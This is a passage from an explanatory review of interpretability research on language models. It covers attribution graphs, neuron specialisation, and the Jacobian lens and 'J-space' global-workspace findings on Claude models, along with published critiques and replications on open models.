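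In the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for "capital" activate a group that promotes naming a capital city. Both lead to "Austin". When Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the Dallas features in the real model, the Texas features weakened and the group for naming a capital hardly changed. When they inhibited the "capital" features, that group weakened and the Texas features hardly changed. The two steps can therefore be disrupted separately, and each depends on particular earlier features. The graph also contains a path from Dallas to Austin that skips Texas.

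Some features were confined to one place in the text. When the model was asked to continue a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Steering those features changed that line's final word only when done at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they tried.

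These examples were chosen from cases where the method worked. Lindsey and colleagues report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The replacement model doesn't reproduce the original exactly, so each graph includes error nodes, which represent the difference and have no interpretation. The method also takes attention patterns from the original model without explaining how they arise. For the Mary and John sentence, a graph could therefore show the name "Mary" moving to the output, but it would not show how the S-inhibition heads make the name movers attend to "Mary".

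### Single neurons

Neurons are the smallest units anyone has proposed as representing individual concepts, and several studies from late 2026 argue that they are much more specialized than most researchers believed. Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate cases. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, about 90% of these cases had one main function, another 7% had two related ones, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata warns that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and what one accepts as a single function.

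In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations in those blocks, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. So at any one moment this model relies mostly on a small minority of its neurons. Short written descriptions of the neurons were also enough to tell passages where a neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Other models need a larger share of their neurons. For the same rise in error, inneratom-ai found that the smallest Gemma 3 model had to keep 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest 21.5%.

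Even if each neuron has only one job, several neurons may share that job, so a concept need not have its own neuron. In the first part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. Those neurons mostly represent concepts related to the fact, so the fact can be read from them even though it is not stored in any single one.

Even a concept that only one neuron writes can have many readers, because what the neuron adds to the residual stream is available to every later layer. Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the vectors kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, so a component in layer 25 could directly use what a neuron wrote in layer 5. They also describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds "John" whether the prompt is about the password cracker John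 the Ripper or about who wrote one of the Gospels. The model has 32 layers, so few remain that could read that neuron's output. An early neuron that wrote the same vector would have far more potential readers, so counting the neurons that write "John" would not show how many components could read it.

### From a small circuit to local information

A circuit study identifies the components that matter for one output on one kind of prompt, whereas the claim that information is local covers every component that reads it, on any text. Suppose some head in GPT-2 small used the repetition of "John" to help decide whether a later sentence should say "he". Changing that head would not alter the gap between "Mary" and "John" at the end of the first sentence, so path patching would not identify it. The recovery test would then ablate it along with everything else outside the circuit, and the circuit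 would still score 87%.

Some evidence suggests that this circuit shares its parts with others. Induction heads are named for a different job, continuing a sequence that has appeared before. Wang and colleagues confirmed that two of the heads in their circuit do this on random tokens, raising the score of the token that followed the current one last time. In the Mary and John sentences, the same heads supply a location. Two of the three duplicate-token heads are in the model's first layer. *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, a 2026 study of connections in the same model, found that the first two layers consist mostly of heads whose output many later heads can read. Nobody has shown that many heads do read the duplicate signal, but the evidence gives no reason to think that only four can.

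Attribution graphs have the same limitation, since pruning removes whatever does not affect the output under study. The Dallas graph shows "Texas" contributing to "Austin". It can't show whether the same representation would also be used to answer a question about the state's governor or its largest city, because neither question is in the prompt. Finding out requires starting from the representation and applying the test for broadcast, which makes the same swap across many tasks. If a swap strong enough to work changed only the original answer, that would be much better evidence of local use than the size of the circuit.

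## A lens for representations a model could put into words

Making the same swap in many tasks requires knowing which direction represents the concept. Circuit studies don't supply one, and a probe finds one only for a concept that someone has chosen in advance. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which gives a direction for every token in a model's vocabulary at every layer. It finds these directions by estimating what each activation tends to make the model say.

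### From a small change to a list of words

A change to the residual stream at one position in layer 20 passes through the remaining layers and alters the final-layer vectors at that position and later ones. If the change is small enough, doubling it doubles the result, so a matrix called the Jacobian can describe the relationship. For a residual stream with *d* dimensions, the Jacobian has *d* rows and *d* columns. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is the change in the *i*th number of the final vector per unit change in the *j*th number at layer 20.

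The Jacobian differs from one text to another and from one pair of positions to another. Gurnee and colleagues compute it on 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens, drawn from text like the model's pretraining data, and take the average. If **h**(ℓ, *t*) is the vector at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *L* is the final layer, then

*J*(ℓ) = E[ ∂**h**(*L*, *t*′) / ∂**h**(ℓ, *t*) ]

where E stands for the average over texts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ at or after *t*. To read an activation **h** from layer ℓ, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own last steps, a rescaling and the unembedding matrix *W*:

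lens(**h**) = softmax( *W* norm( *J*(ℓ) **h** ) )

The result is a probability for every token, and the most probable tokens form a short list of words. Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of **h** with one row of the matrix *WJ*(ℓ). That row is the token's lens direction, and researchers can use it to read or edit an activation.

Averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with how it is using the concept at that moment. Strengthening the "spider" representation may push the model towards "eight" in a question about legs, but probably won't in a text about pest control. Across many texts, such effects should largely cancel out, leaving the tendency to say "spider".

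Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction **v** of length 1, they show that

‖*J***v**‖ = *a* × *ρ*₁ × *ρ*₂

Here *a* is the average size of the effect that a small change along **v** has on the final layer. The other two factors run from 0 to 1 and measure how consistent that effect is across later positions (*ρ*₁) and across texts (*ρ*₂). A direction with an effect of 10 and consistencies of 0.1 and 0.5 has a product of 0.5. The lens gives more weight to a direction with an effect of 2 and consistencies of 0.8 and 0.7, because its product is 1.12. None of the three factors depends on how much the activations vary along **v**, so a direction that stands out in the lens can account for almost any share of the variance, including a very small one.

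The lens therefore favours concepts that affect the output in the same way wherever they occur. We would expect this of a shared format, but the lens doesn't measure how many components read a direction. A direction that only one later component reads could also pass the filter if that component always used it in the same way.

Most other choices in the method make little difference. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues stop at the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes adds noise. Holding attention patterns fixed while computing the derivatives can make ablating the resulting directions somewhat more effective. Ten texts are enough to beat the older lenses, and using all 1,000 brings modest further gains. Including later positions matters more. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda notes that versions restricted to the current position score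 only slightly better than the logit lens.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) found in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* that a small minority of position pairs accounts for most of the total effect, and that the rest mostly add noise. A lens built from only the 10% to 20% of positions with the largest effects recovered correct intermediate concepts considerably better.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

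If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens, which assumes that a direction means the same thing at every layer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) notes that Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens useless on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". In the logit lens, "spider" appears only after layer 26, and lower layers give continuations such as "been" and "not". In the Jacobian lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first from layer 22 to layer 24. The Jacobian lens's lead varies. It was six layers out of 42 for a question about the Eiffel Tower in *JLence*, a small reproduction on open models, and at most two layers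 in *MicroLens* (2026), which examined when final answers become readable.

Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens also applies a matrix at each layer, plus a constant vector. Both are trained so that the readout matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible, which makes the lens good at prediction but poor at showing intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on a prompt that Sonnet 4.5 answers with "red" after working out that the question is about Mars. Through successive layers, the top word in the Jacobian lens was "color", then "Mars", then "red". In the tuned lens, "red" was on top from layer 38 onwards, where layers are numbered from 0 to 100 as percentages of the model's depth. "Mars" appeared in some of the tuned lens's lists, but below "red".

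Nanda's explanation is that regression learns whatever tends to follow from an activation, including what later layers compute from it. A Jacobian measures the response to a tiny change, which is too small to trigger those later computations.

Regression and averaging derivatives can produce different readouts. Suppose the strength of "spider" is 0 in half of all texts and 10 in the other half, and a later circuit adds 20 to the score for "eight" whenever the strength is above 5. The score is 20 higher in the texts where the strength is 10 higher, so regression gives a slope of 2, and its readout of "spider" will include "eight". But a tiny change in strength at 0 or 10 doesn't cross the threshold, so the derivative is 0 in every text. The average derivative is then 0 as well, which leaves "eight" out of the readout.

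This depends on how the activations are distributed. Yan and colleagues use a result called Stein's lemma to show that if activations followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the average Jacobian would be exactly the regression slope:

E[ ∂*f*/∂**h** ] = Cov( *f*(**h**), **h** ) Cov(**h**)⁻¹

where *f* is the computation that the remaining layers perform. In the example, a bell curve centred on 5 would place many texts close to the threshold, where the score climbs steeply, and the average derivative would pick up the jump. Ostrow and colleagues object that this is a poor model of real activations, which contain a few values far larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues themselves treat the departure from regression as an error in the lens. They found on Qwen3-8B that it shrinks towards the output, and they use this to explain why early layers give unreadable lists. Yet if regression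 skips ahead to the answer, some of that "error" is presumably what makes the lens useful.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lenses on six sets of prompts for which they knew the unspoken intermediate in advance. The Jacobian lens recovered the most intermediates on all six. Its margin over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and much larger for poetry, misspelled words and prompts in several languages. The tuned lens came last and found almost nothing on two of the sets. However, the tuned lens was the best of the three at predicting the next token, and the Jacobian lens was the worst.

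Swaps along the two older lenses' directions also change a model's answers, though less often than swaps along the newer lens's directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, therefore slightly overstates the difference when it describes the older lenses as decoding tools with little use for intervention. Gurnee and colleagues say that the logit lens captures much of the same structure as the newer lens and that they find it very useful in practice.

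### Why words are a good guide

Nanda, who wrote the review at Anthropic's request, uses the Michael Jordan example to explain why the direction that makes a model output "basketball" should also be the one its components use to compute something about basketball. The model stores the concept at the "Jordan" position and outputs the word a few tokens later, so the derivative of the word's score with respect to the earlier activation should line up with the stored concept. In a news story, other components might use the same concept to predict a mention of a stadium. If they all read the same direction, the texts in which the model outputs "basketball" are enough to find it. Later positions help because "basketball" is unlikely to come straight after "Jordan" but plausible soon afterwards.

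Nanda also hypothesises that, during training, the direction that components share for a concept might drift towards the one the unembedding uses for that concept's word. On this account, nearly any shared direction would work, as long as the components that use it keep to it through a huge number of updates. But some texts lead the model simply to say the concept, which favours the unembedding's direction, while pressures towards other directions vary from text to text and tend to cancel. Nobody has tested this directly.

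On either account the lens is approximate, because concepts and tokens need not match one to one. Nanda expects the inaccuracy to cause more problems when intervening on activations than when reading them. Ablating a slightly wrong direction leaves part of the concept behind, and adding such a direction introduces something unintended.

### The J-space

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are more lens directions than are needed to build any activation whatsoever. Describing an activation as a mixture of lens directions is informative only if the mixture is small. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of vectors of the form

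*c*₁**v**₁ + *c*₂**v**₂ + … + *c*ₖ**v**ₖ

in which every **v** is a lens direction, no coefficient is negative, and *k* is at most about 25. Despite the name, this is not a space in the usual mathematical sense. Imagine a flat plane with three lens directions and *k* = 1. The J-space is then three rays starting from the same point. A vector on the "spider" ray belongs to it and so does one on the "web" ray, but their sum lies between the rays and doesn't.

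The J-space part of an activation is the point in this set nearest to it, and the remainder is the activation minus that point. Gurnee and colleagues approximate the nearest point with a search that adds one direction at a time. Because many lens directions are similar, different mixtures can fit the activation almost equally well, so which concepts count as active is somewhat arbitrary in borderline cases.

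### Swapping one concept for another

To exchange a concept with lens direction **v**ₛ for one with direction **v**ₜ, Gurnee and colleagues put the two side by side in a matrix *V* and compute

**c** = *V*⁺**h**

**h**′ = **h** + *V*( σ(**c**) − **c** )

*V*⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which finds the amounts of the two directions that together best account for **h**, and σ switches those two amounts.

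Let "spider" be (1, 0, 0), "ant" be (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation be (5.6, 0.8, 2). The dot products of the activation with the two directions are 5.6 and 4.0, which would suggest nearly as much "ant" as "spider". Most of the 4.0 is there only because the directions overlap. The pseudoinverse gives the correct amounts, 5 and 1, since

5 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (5.6, 0.8, 0)

After the swap, the amounts are 1 and 5, and the activation becomes (4, 4, 2). The third number is still 2 because both directions have a zero in that position. In most of the experiments, the researchers make this swap at every position and over a range of layers.

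### Tests on what the model reports

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "Soccer" was prominent in the lens just before the answer, and swapping it for "Rugby" made the model answer "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, such swaps brought the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time. This is not very surprising, because the researchers built the lens from effects on what the model says. The result doesn't rule out that another direction for "rugby", outside the J-space, would work equally well.

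They tested this with concept vectors made without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before the reply to "Tell me about" the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a J-space part, built from 16 lens directions, and a much larger remainder. Swapping the J-space part succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder. When they also held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, so that later layers could not write the new concept back into the J-space, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to zero.

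The experiment compared the changes after scaling them all to the same size. The J-space part is naturally much smaller than the other part, so the result shows that it has far more influence on reports for its size, but not how the two parts compare at their natural strengths.

### Tests on unspoken intermediates

Reasoning is a harder test than report because the concept being swapped appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The swap from "spider" to "ant", which changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6, was a test of reasoning. Gurnee and colleagues repeated it on 50 two-step questions, choosing each replacement at random from the same category. They counted a swap as successful only if the matching answer became the model's top prediction. Swaps succeeded in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

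Some cases outside factual recall are more striking:

- Sonnet 4.5 completed "The soldier marched into the night" with a line ending in "coming fight". With "fight" swapped for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also influenced the word before it.
- Asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese word for "big". Swapping the English directions "big" and "bigger" for "long" and "longer" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".
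- The model saw a series of choices between A and B that ended in A, along with a statement that the last outcome had made it happy or sad, and had to choose again. At the full stop ending the prompt, the lens showed words like "repeat" in the happy version and "switch" in the sad one. Exchanging these between the versions reversed both choices.

Nanda finds the last case especially convincing because representing "repeat" or "switch" at a full stop would not help a model predict the next token.

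As with reports, the researchers checked whether a representation found without the lens behaved the same way. For each intermediate, they averaged activations over prompts that imply it through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average for all the intermediates. The J-space part of the resulting vectors, now built from 25 lens directions, typically accounted for 10% to 15% of the variance. Over 90 questions, swapping that part produced the matching answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens directions themselves (60%). Swapping the remainder still worked in 28% of trials, but this fell to 6% when they kept the intermediate's J-space coordinates at their original values.

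Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the remainder mostly acts by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space. That is probably right, although the 6% figure is slightly ambiguous. Keeping the coordinates fixed leaves the original concept in the J-space, where it can compete with the new one. The result shows which signal has more influence when the two conflict, and the remainder might have a larger effect without that competition.

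In one arithmetic problem, the lens showed the intermediate results in the order they are calculated. Opus 4.5 answers "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the last few layers. The researchers then replaced each value without using the lens, by adding the difference between the average activations for two numbers at a single layer. Replacing 21 around layer 71 changed the answer, as did replacing 42 around layer 79, while replacing 49 worked only near the end. Because the two methods agree closely, the order is unlikely to be an artefact of the lens.

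### Does the swap smuggle in the answer?

A less interesting possible explanation for the spider result is that the direction for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", and the direction for "ant" with the one for "6". Swapping the animals would then swap the answers too, even if the model never used the animal as an intermediate step. Nanda considers a more elaborate version, in which the direction for "Paris" is roughly the direction for "France" plus a general one for being a capital city. A model could then identify "something French" and "a capital" in parallel and add them.

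To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped either the intermediate or the answer over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate worked only through an answer hidden inside it, both swaps should start to work at the same depth, but swaps of the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier. Nanda accepts this as a reply to both versions of the objection, because a general "Frenchness" would make the two swaps about equally effective in the same layers.

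The reply holds for the Claude models but may not hold for others. When Nanda and two collaborators tried two-step questions on Qwen3.6-27B, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and included pairs like France and Paris that are related in this simple way. Anyone who uses such swaps as evidence of a reasoning step therefore has to repeat the comparison for the model and questions they are studying.

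Another result on the same arithmetic problem addresses the objection without relying on timing. The researchers replaced each of two intermediate values in Sonnet 4.5 with 63, one at a time. When 63 replaced 42, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When it replaced 21, the top answer became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. If the direction for "63" had also encoded an answer, that answer would have been the same both times. The different answers are what one would expect if later components apply the next operation to whatever number is present. This is only one problem, but the result is hard to explain by overlap between directions.

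### One token at a time, and no grammar

The lens has directions only for single tokens. "Photosynthesis" takes several, and when it was the unspoken step in answering a question, the closest match from the lens was "phot". Many models also give each digit its own token, so they have no token for twenty-two. Gurnee and colleagues think this limit explains some of their failed swaps, because the direction the model uses for a concept may not match any single token's direction.

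The vocabulary thus partly determines what the lens can show. Qwen models have single tokens for some whole Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". In preliminary work with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda found such phrases in the readout at ambiguous sentences, for example where a line break suggests that apparent prose is a poem. English has no single token for that phrase, so the lens could not identify the same state in a model with a mainly English vocabulary, even if the model represented it.

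Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. For the template lens, they had Claude write passages that lead up to each of about 12,700 common words and stop just before it. If **μ**(*w*) is the average activation at the end of the passages for word *w*, **μ** the overall average and Σ the covariance, the word's direction is

**t**(*w*) = (Σ + λ*I*)⁻¹ ( **μ**(*w*) − **μ** )

where λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. By Stein's lemma this would approximate the Jacobian lens if activations were Gaussian. It works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, and swapping Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the nationality the model gave for the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But it is a form of regression, and like the tuned lens it sometimes skips ahead to the answer.

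The oracle lens produces short phrases. One trained model proposes them and another turns them into directions. On a function with a bug, one of the phrases was "delete keys while iterating", which is much more informative than a list of single words could be. But the oracle lens takes far more compute, and on Haiku 4.5 its phrases accounted for only 31% of the variance, after a rescaling that evens out the dimensions.

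Longer phrases only partly solve a different problem, which Gurnee and colleagues call the "bag of concepts". A readout containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the words are related. A reader can guess that the spider has eight legs, but "doctor", "nurse" and "treated" could mean that the doctor treated the nurse or that the nurse treated the doctor. The experiments by Dawlah and colleagues described earlier suggest that the problem isn't just in how the readout presents the concepts, since their probe found little sign in the J-space part of who had acted on whom.

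## Evidence that many components read one shared format

A representation counts as broadcast if it serves many different computations and many components read it. Gurnee and colleagues tested the first condition on Claude Sonnet 4.5 by making the same swap on prompts with different questions. They tested the second by measuring how strongly the model's weights connect to lens directions.

### One swap, several questions

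The best-known prompts in the first test all name France, for example "the capital of France is" and "France is on the continent of". The researchers swapped the lens directions for "France" and "China" at every position across a band of middle layers, making the same edit whatever the prompt asked. The model answered with China's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a short summary of the work, adds a question about currency, which the model answered with the yuan.

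Answers like "Beijing" and "Asia" mean that later components used the swapped-in country to compute their results. If the direction had only pushed the model to say "China", the model would have said "China" every time.

All four answers changed together. Anthropic concludes that they depend on a single shared representation, reasoning that if different questions used separate copies, at most one answer would have changed. But separate copies could produce the same result if the model always writes them together, as in the redundant example described earlier. The lens direction for "France" can then combine all the copies, so a swap along it would change every copy at once.

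A bigger problem is that one reader could account for all the answers. In Nanda's account of the Michael Jordan example, MLP blocks look up everything the model has stored about him before the model has determined which fact is needed. If countries work the same way, a single lookup stage could read "China" and write "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia", and later components would choose among them. So the France test shows that one representation has several uses, but not how many components read it.

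Gurnee and colleagues extended the test to months, animals and number words, with four items and four questions in each category. They tried all twelve possible swaps of one item for another on each of the sixteen questions, for a total of 192 trials. In 76 trials (40%), the correct answer for the swapped-in item became the model's top prediction. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101 trials (53%).

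Success depended heavily on the category. Swaps between countries worked in 42 of 48 trials, and swaps between number words never worked. Months and animals together had 34 successes in 96 trials, most of them for months.

Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, as measured by the cosine between the activation and the concept's lens direction, averaged over the positions of the concept and of the answer. A swap can only exchange what is there. If an activation contains 5 units of "France" and 0.2 of "China", the swap moves 4.8 units from "France" to "China". If it contains 0.5 units of "seven" and 0.2 of "four", the swap moves only 0.3 units, and anything that represents seven along other directions stays in place. In most failed trials the model kept its original answer, but the answer for the swapped-in item often appeared further down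 its ranking. The small size of these swaps is probably also why doubling the strength helped.

The failure with number words could mean that the model handles small numbers outside the shared format, or that it represents them along directions that don't match those of the tokens "four" and "seven". The arithmetic experiment described earlier fits the second explanation better, because different operations could read the same intermediate number even though the researchers had inserted it without using the lens. But that experiment tested only one problem, with two-digit values, so the result may not carry over to number words.

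### Measuring the readers

The weights can show how strongly later components respond to a direction on any text. Gurnee and colleagues define the *MLP gain* of a direction **v** of length 1 as

gain(**v**) = ‖MLP(**v**)‖ / median ‖MLP(**r**)‖

where MLP is the next layer's MLP block and **r** stands for random directions of the same length. A gain of 1 means that the block responds to **v** no more than it does to a random direction.

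For lens directions, the gain is close to 1 in the first third of the model, rises to roughly 10 in the middle layers, and falls again near the output. By comparison, the directions in which single neurons write have a gain near 1 at every depth, so the next block does not particularly amplify a typical neuron's output.

Gain has two weaknesses as a measure of broadcast. Measuring it involves feeding the block one direction on its own, whereas a real activation contains many others that can change how neurons respond. Gain also measures the size of the block's output, which could be large just because a few neurons respond very strongly.

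In an appendix to the paper, the researchers pooled equal numbers of lens directions and neuron output directions, then found which direction best matched each neuron's weights. By chance, the best match would be a lens direction for 50% of neurons. The actual share was about 15% before the middle layers and 60% to 65% in the middle layers. This shows that many neurons connect to the set of lens directions, but each might connect to a different word, so it doesn't show that many neurons read the same word, such as "France".

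Another measure in the appendix, *tail energy*, applies to one direction at a time. It takes the cosine between the direction and each neuron's weights and discards those small enough to be likely coincidences, using a cutoff that random directions exceed only 0.1% of the time. Tail energy is the sum of the squares of the remaining cosines, divided by the same sum for random directions. Lens directions score well above 1 in the middle layers, both for neurons that read from the stream and for those that write to it. Neuron output directions score about 1.

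Anthropic's summary says that far more components read from and write to J-space patterns than ordinary ones, in places "by a factor of about a hundred". The paper's text does not give this number, but a ratio of squares could easily reach it, so the most likely source is tail energy. If so, the number does not mean that a hundred times as many components read from and write to J-space patterns.

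For example, suppose a residual stream has 10,000 dimensions and a layer has 40,000 neurons. A random direction passes the cutoff, a cosine of about 0.033, with around 40 neurons, and the squares of those cosines add up to a tail energy of roughly 0.05. A direction that has a cosine of 0.11 with each of 400 neurons has a tail energy of nearly 5, about a hundred times as much, because it connects to ten times as many neurons about three times as strongly. This hundredfold difference is compatible with a gain of 10, since gain compares lengths and tail energy compares squares.

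Neurons that read lens directions are most common early in the middle layers, and neurons that write to them are most common late. Gurnee and colleagues take this to mean that many components read the shared format as soon as it forms, while much of the later writing prepares the output.

### The middle layers

The paper places the shared format between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Part of the evidence comes from comparing how the lens directions for different words relate to one another at each layer, such as whether "spider" is closer to "ant" than to "France". In Sonnet 4.5, these relationships divide the layers into three blocks, which the paper labels sensory, workspace and motor: roughly the first third, a long middle block and a short final one.

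Other statistics change at about the same depths. In the first third of the layers, the lens's scores look close to random noise. From 38% of the way through the model, they concentrate on a few words, and the top word is more likely to persist from one position to the next. In the last few layers, the top word is usually the next token.

All of these measurements depend on the lens. The first third of the layers might contain a shared format that the lens cannot read, because the lens relies on an average effect across all the layers in between. The researchers therefore looked for a change at layer 38 without using the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" followed by a country, and replaced the country's input vector with varying mixtures of two countries' vectors. In early layers, the activation moved gradually from one country to the other as the mixture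 changed. From about layer 38 onward, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

Something does seem to change near that depth, though gradually. Since about layer 21, the activation had been switching over a narrower and narrower range of mixtures.

Each word's direction can also change from layer to layer within a clear middle block. The comparison uses only the relationships between directions within a layer, and these would stay the same if all the directions rotated together. Gurnee and colleagues found evidence that the directions do change. At the start of the block, a word's lens direction is nearly at right angles to the direction the unembedding uses for that word. About 20 percentage points deeper, the cosine between them has risen to around 0.7. The shared format therefore changes gradually with depth, and the lens needs a separate direction for each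 layer.

### How much it can hold

To count active directions, the researchers rebuilt each activation from lens directions, adding one at a time. They stopped when the next direction improved the fit no more than a random one would. This took a median of about 25 directions in the middle layers and almost none in the first third. The lens directions accounted for at most 10% of the activation's variance beyond what random directions could explain.

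Twenty-five directions represent fewer than 25 separate ideas, because some of them stand for related words. After Sonnet 4.5 had read only the word "shark" at the start of a list, the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "ocean" and "submarine". Gurnee and colleagues gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which of the listed words ranked among the top 25 in any middle layer. When the words were unrelated, about six of the words already read ranked there at a time, and this number did not grow as the list went on. In any single layer, only one or two did.

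When the words all came from one category, by contrast, nearly all 80 appeared in the lens within the first few items, including those the model hadn't reached yet. The model seems to have represented the category "animal", which the lens shows as many animal names, and was probably not remembering 80 individual animals. When the list switched to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

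The amount that fits also depends on what the model is doing. In another experiment, the model copied a sentence after being told to concentrate on two things at once. When both were concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, words related to each appeared together at the same position about as often as chance would predict. When one was an arithmetic problem, the two rarely appeared together. At positions where one appeared, the other was also present 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control that paired readings from separate prompts. Adding the second task also reduced the share of trials in which the arithmetic answer appeared anywhere in the response from 95% to 72%.

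The features learned by a sparse autoencoder give a rough idea of what the lens directions leave out. Excluding features that simply promote the next token, only about 15% line up closely with a few lens directions, even in the layers where this share is highest. The rest include a feature for the variable in a countdown loop and another for the first digit of a page range in a citation. Continuing text correctly requires such information, but there is little benefit in making it widely available.

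### Does the method guarantee the result?

Hoel (2026), in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness research*, objects that the paper's account of broadcast may be close to a restatement of how the lens works. The lens selects directions by their effect on the model's later output, and information with a large effect on later output is more likely to be information that later layers use. The objection is serious, though Hoel, a consciousness researcher, spends only a sentence on it and is mostly concerned with whether the theory behind the paper could be proved wrong.

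The mathematics of the lens partly supports it. To find how an activation affects a word's score, one works backwards from the output a layer at a time. If **g** is the direction that raises the score at one layer, then on any given text the direction at the layer before, leaving out attention and rescaling, is

**g** + Σ *s*ₙ (**o**ₙ · **g**) **r**ₙ

where the sum is over the neurons in between. Neuron *n* reads along **r**ₙ and writes along **o**ₙ, and *s*ₙ is how much its output rises for a small rise in its input. The result contains the read vectors of the neurons that help the model say the word. A lens direction, which averages such results over many texts, is therefore likely to overlap with the next layer's neurons more than a random direction does. Some of the high gain comes from this.

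The formula does not determine how many neurons are involved. If a word's score depended on only one neuron in the next layer, the sum would include only that neuron's read vector. Neurons in earlier layers play no part in computing the lens direction, so the finding that many of them write along lens directions is harder to explain as a product of the method.

Gurnee and colleagues also compared the lens directions with a copy of the set rotated as a whole by a random amount, which preserves the angles between directions. They found a distinctive group of attention heads that specialise in copying the real directions from one position to another, but no such group for the rotated ones. This rules out an explanation based only on how the directions are arranged relative to one another. It doesn't answer Hoel's objection, because rotation also removes the directions' connection to the output.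 The paper doesn't report this comparison for MLP gain.

The other comparison used sparse autoencoder features, which are found by a separate method. The features most closely aligned with the J-space had the highest gain, and the less aligned half had a gain near 1. In the early part of the middle block, the most aligned features had higher gain than the lens directions themselves. The researchers suggest that these features are closer to the model's true shared format than directions tied to single tokens. These results make it less likely that high gain is a quirk of the lens's exact vectors. But the researchers used the lens to rank the features, so the most aligned group was again selected for its relation to the output.

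A more informative control would replace the words with random directions at the final layer and trace those back through the same average Jacobian. The resulting directions would also strongly affect the output but would have no connection to words. If their gain were also about 10, the measurement would reflect influence in general. A much lower gain would strengthen the case that verbalizable directions have a special role.

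The France test is less vulnerable to the objection. The lens finds a direction that makes the model more likely to say "China", but nothing in its construction requires that direction to make the model answer "Beijing" when asked about a capital. Hoel suggests that anything a model can report would naturally also be available for reasoning and generalisation. The Spanish passage described earlier is evidence against a strong version of this claim. The model could both report the language and use it to continue the text, yet the swap affected only the report.

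### Three blocks in other models

Hoel also questions the three-block pattern, which the paper shows clearly only for Sonnet 4.5. The boundary between the middle and final blocks depends partly on a decision to exclude layers where the readout mostly matches the coming output. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they made this decision somewhat after the fact and have no principled definition separating the two blocks. They add that the change is more gradual in some models and that sampling only 25 layers makes it look sharper than it is.

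Someone at the company Prime Intellect used Anthropic's code to run a similar analysis on a range of open models. Hoel sees no sharp three-part structure in the results, though the post describes them as early and not an exact replication. Nanda and two collaborators found somewhat similar but less distinct blocks in Qwen3.6-27B. They counted four or five, with two or three overlapping bands where Sonnet 4.5 has one middle block.

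Hoel reasons that without a stable middle block, the model has no "space" in which to keep contents available. The blocks matter less for the narrower question of which components read what, because many components in the next few layers can read a direction even if the format changes after that. In a model without a long middle block, broadcast might extend over fewer layers, and an overseer would then need to check more layers.

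### Replications

Nanda's team built their lens for Qwen3.6-27B from only 25 texts and repeated several of the paper's experiments. Some of the experiments needed new questions suited to a weaker model.

| Experiment | Result on Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item the model is about to name | Weak but positive effect |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success |
| Prompts in several languages | Reading and swapping both worked |
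| Misspelled words | Worked |
| Associations | Low scores, but related words ranked high |
| Two-step facts | Swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate |
| Poetry | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

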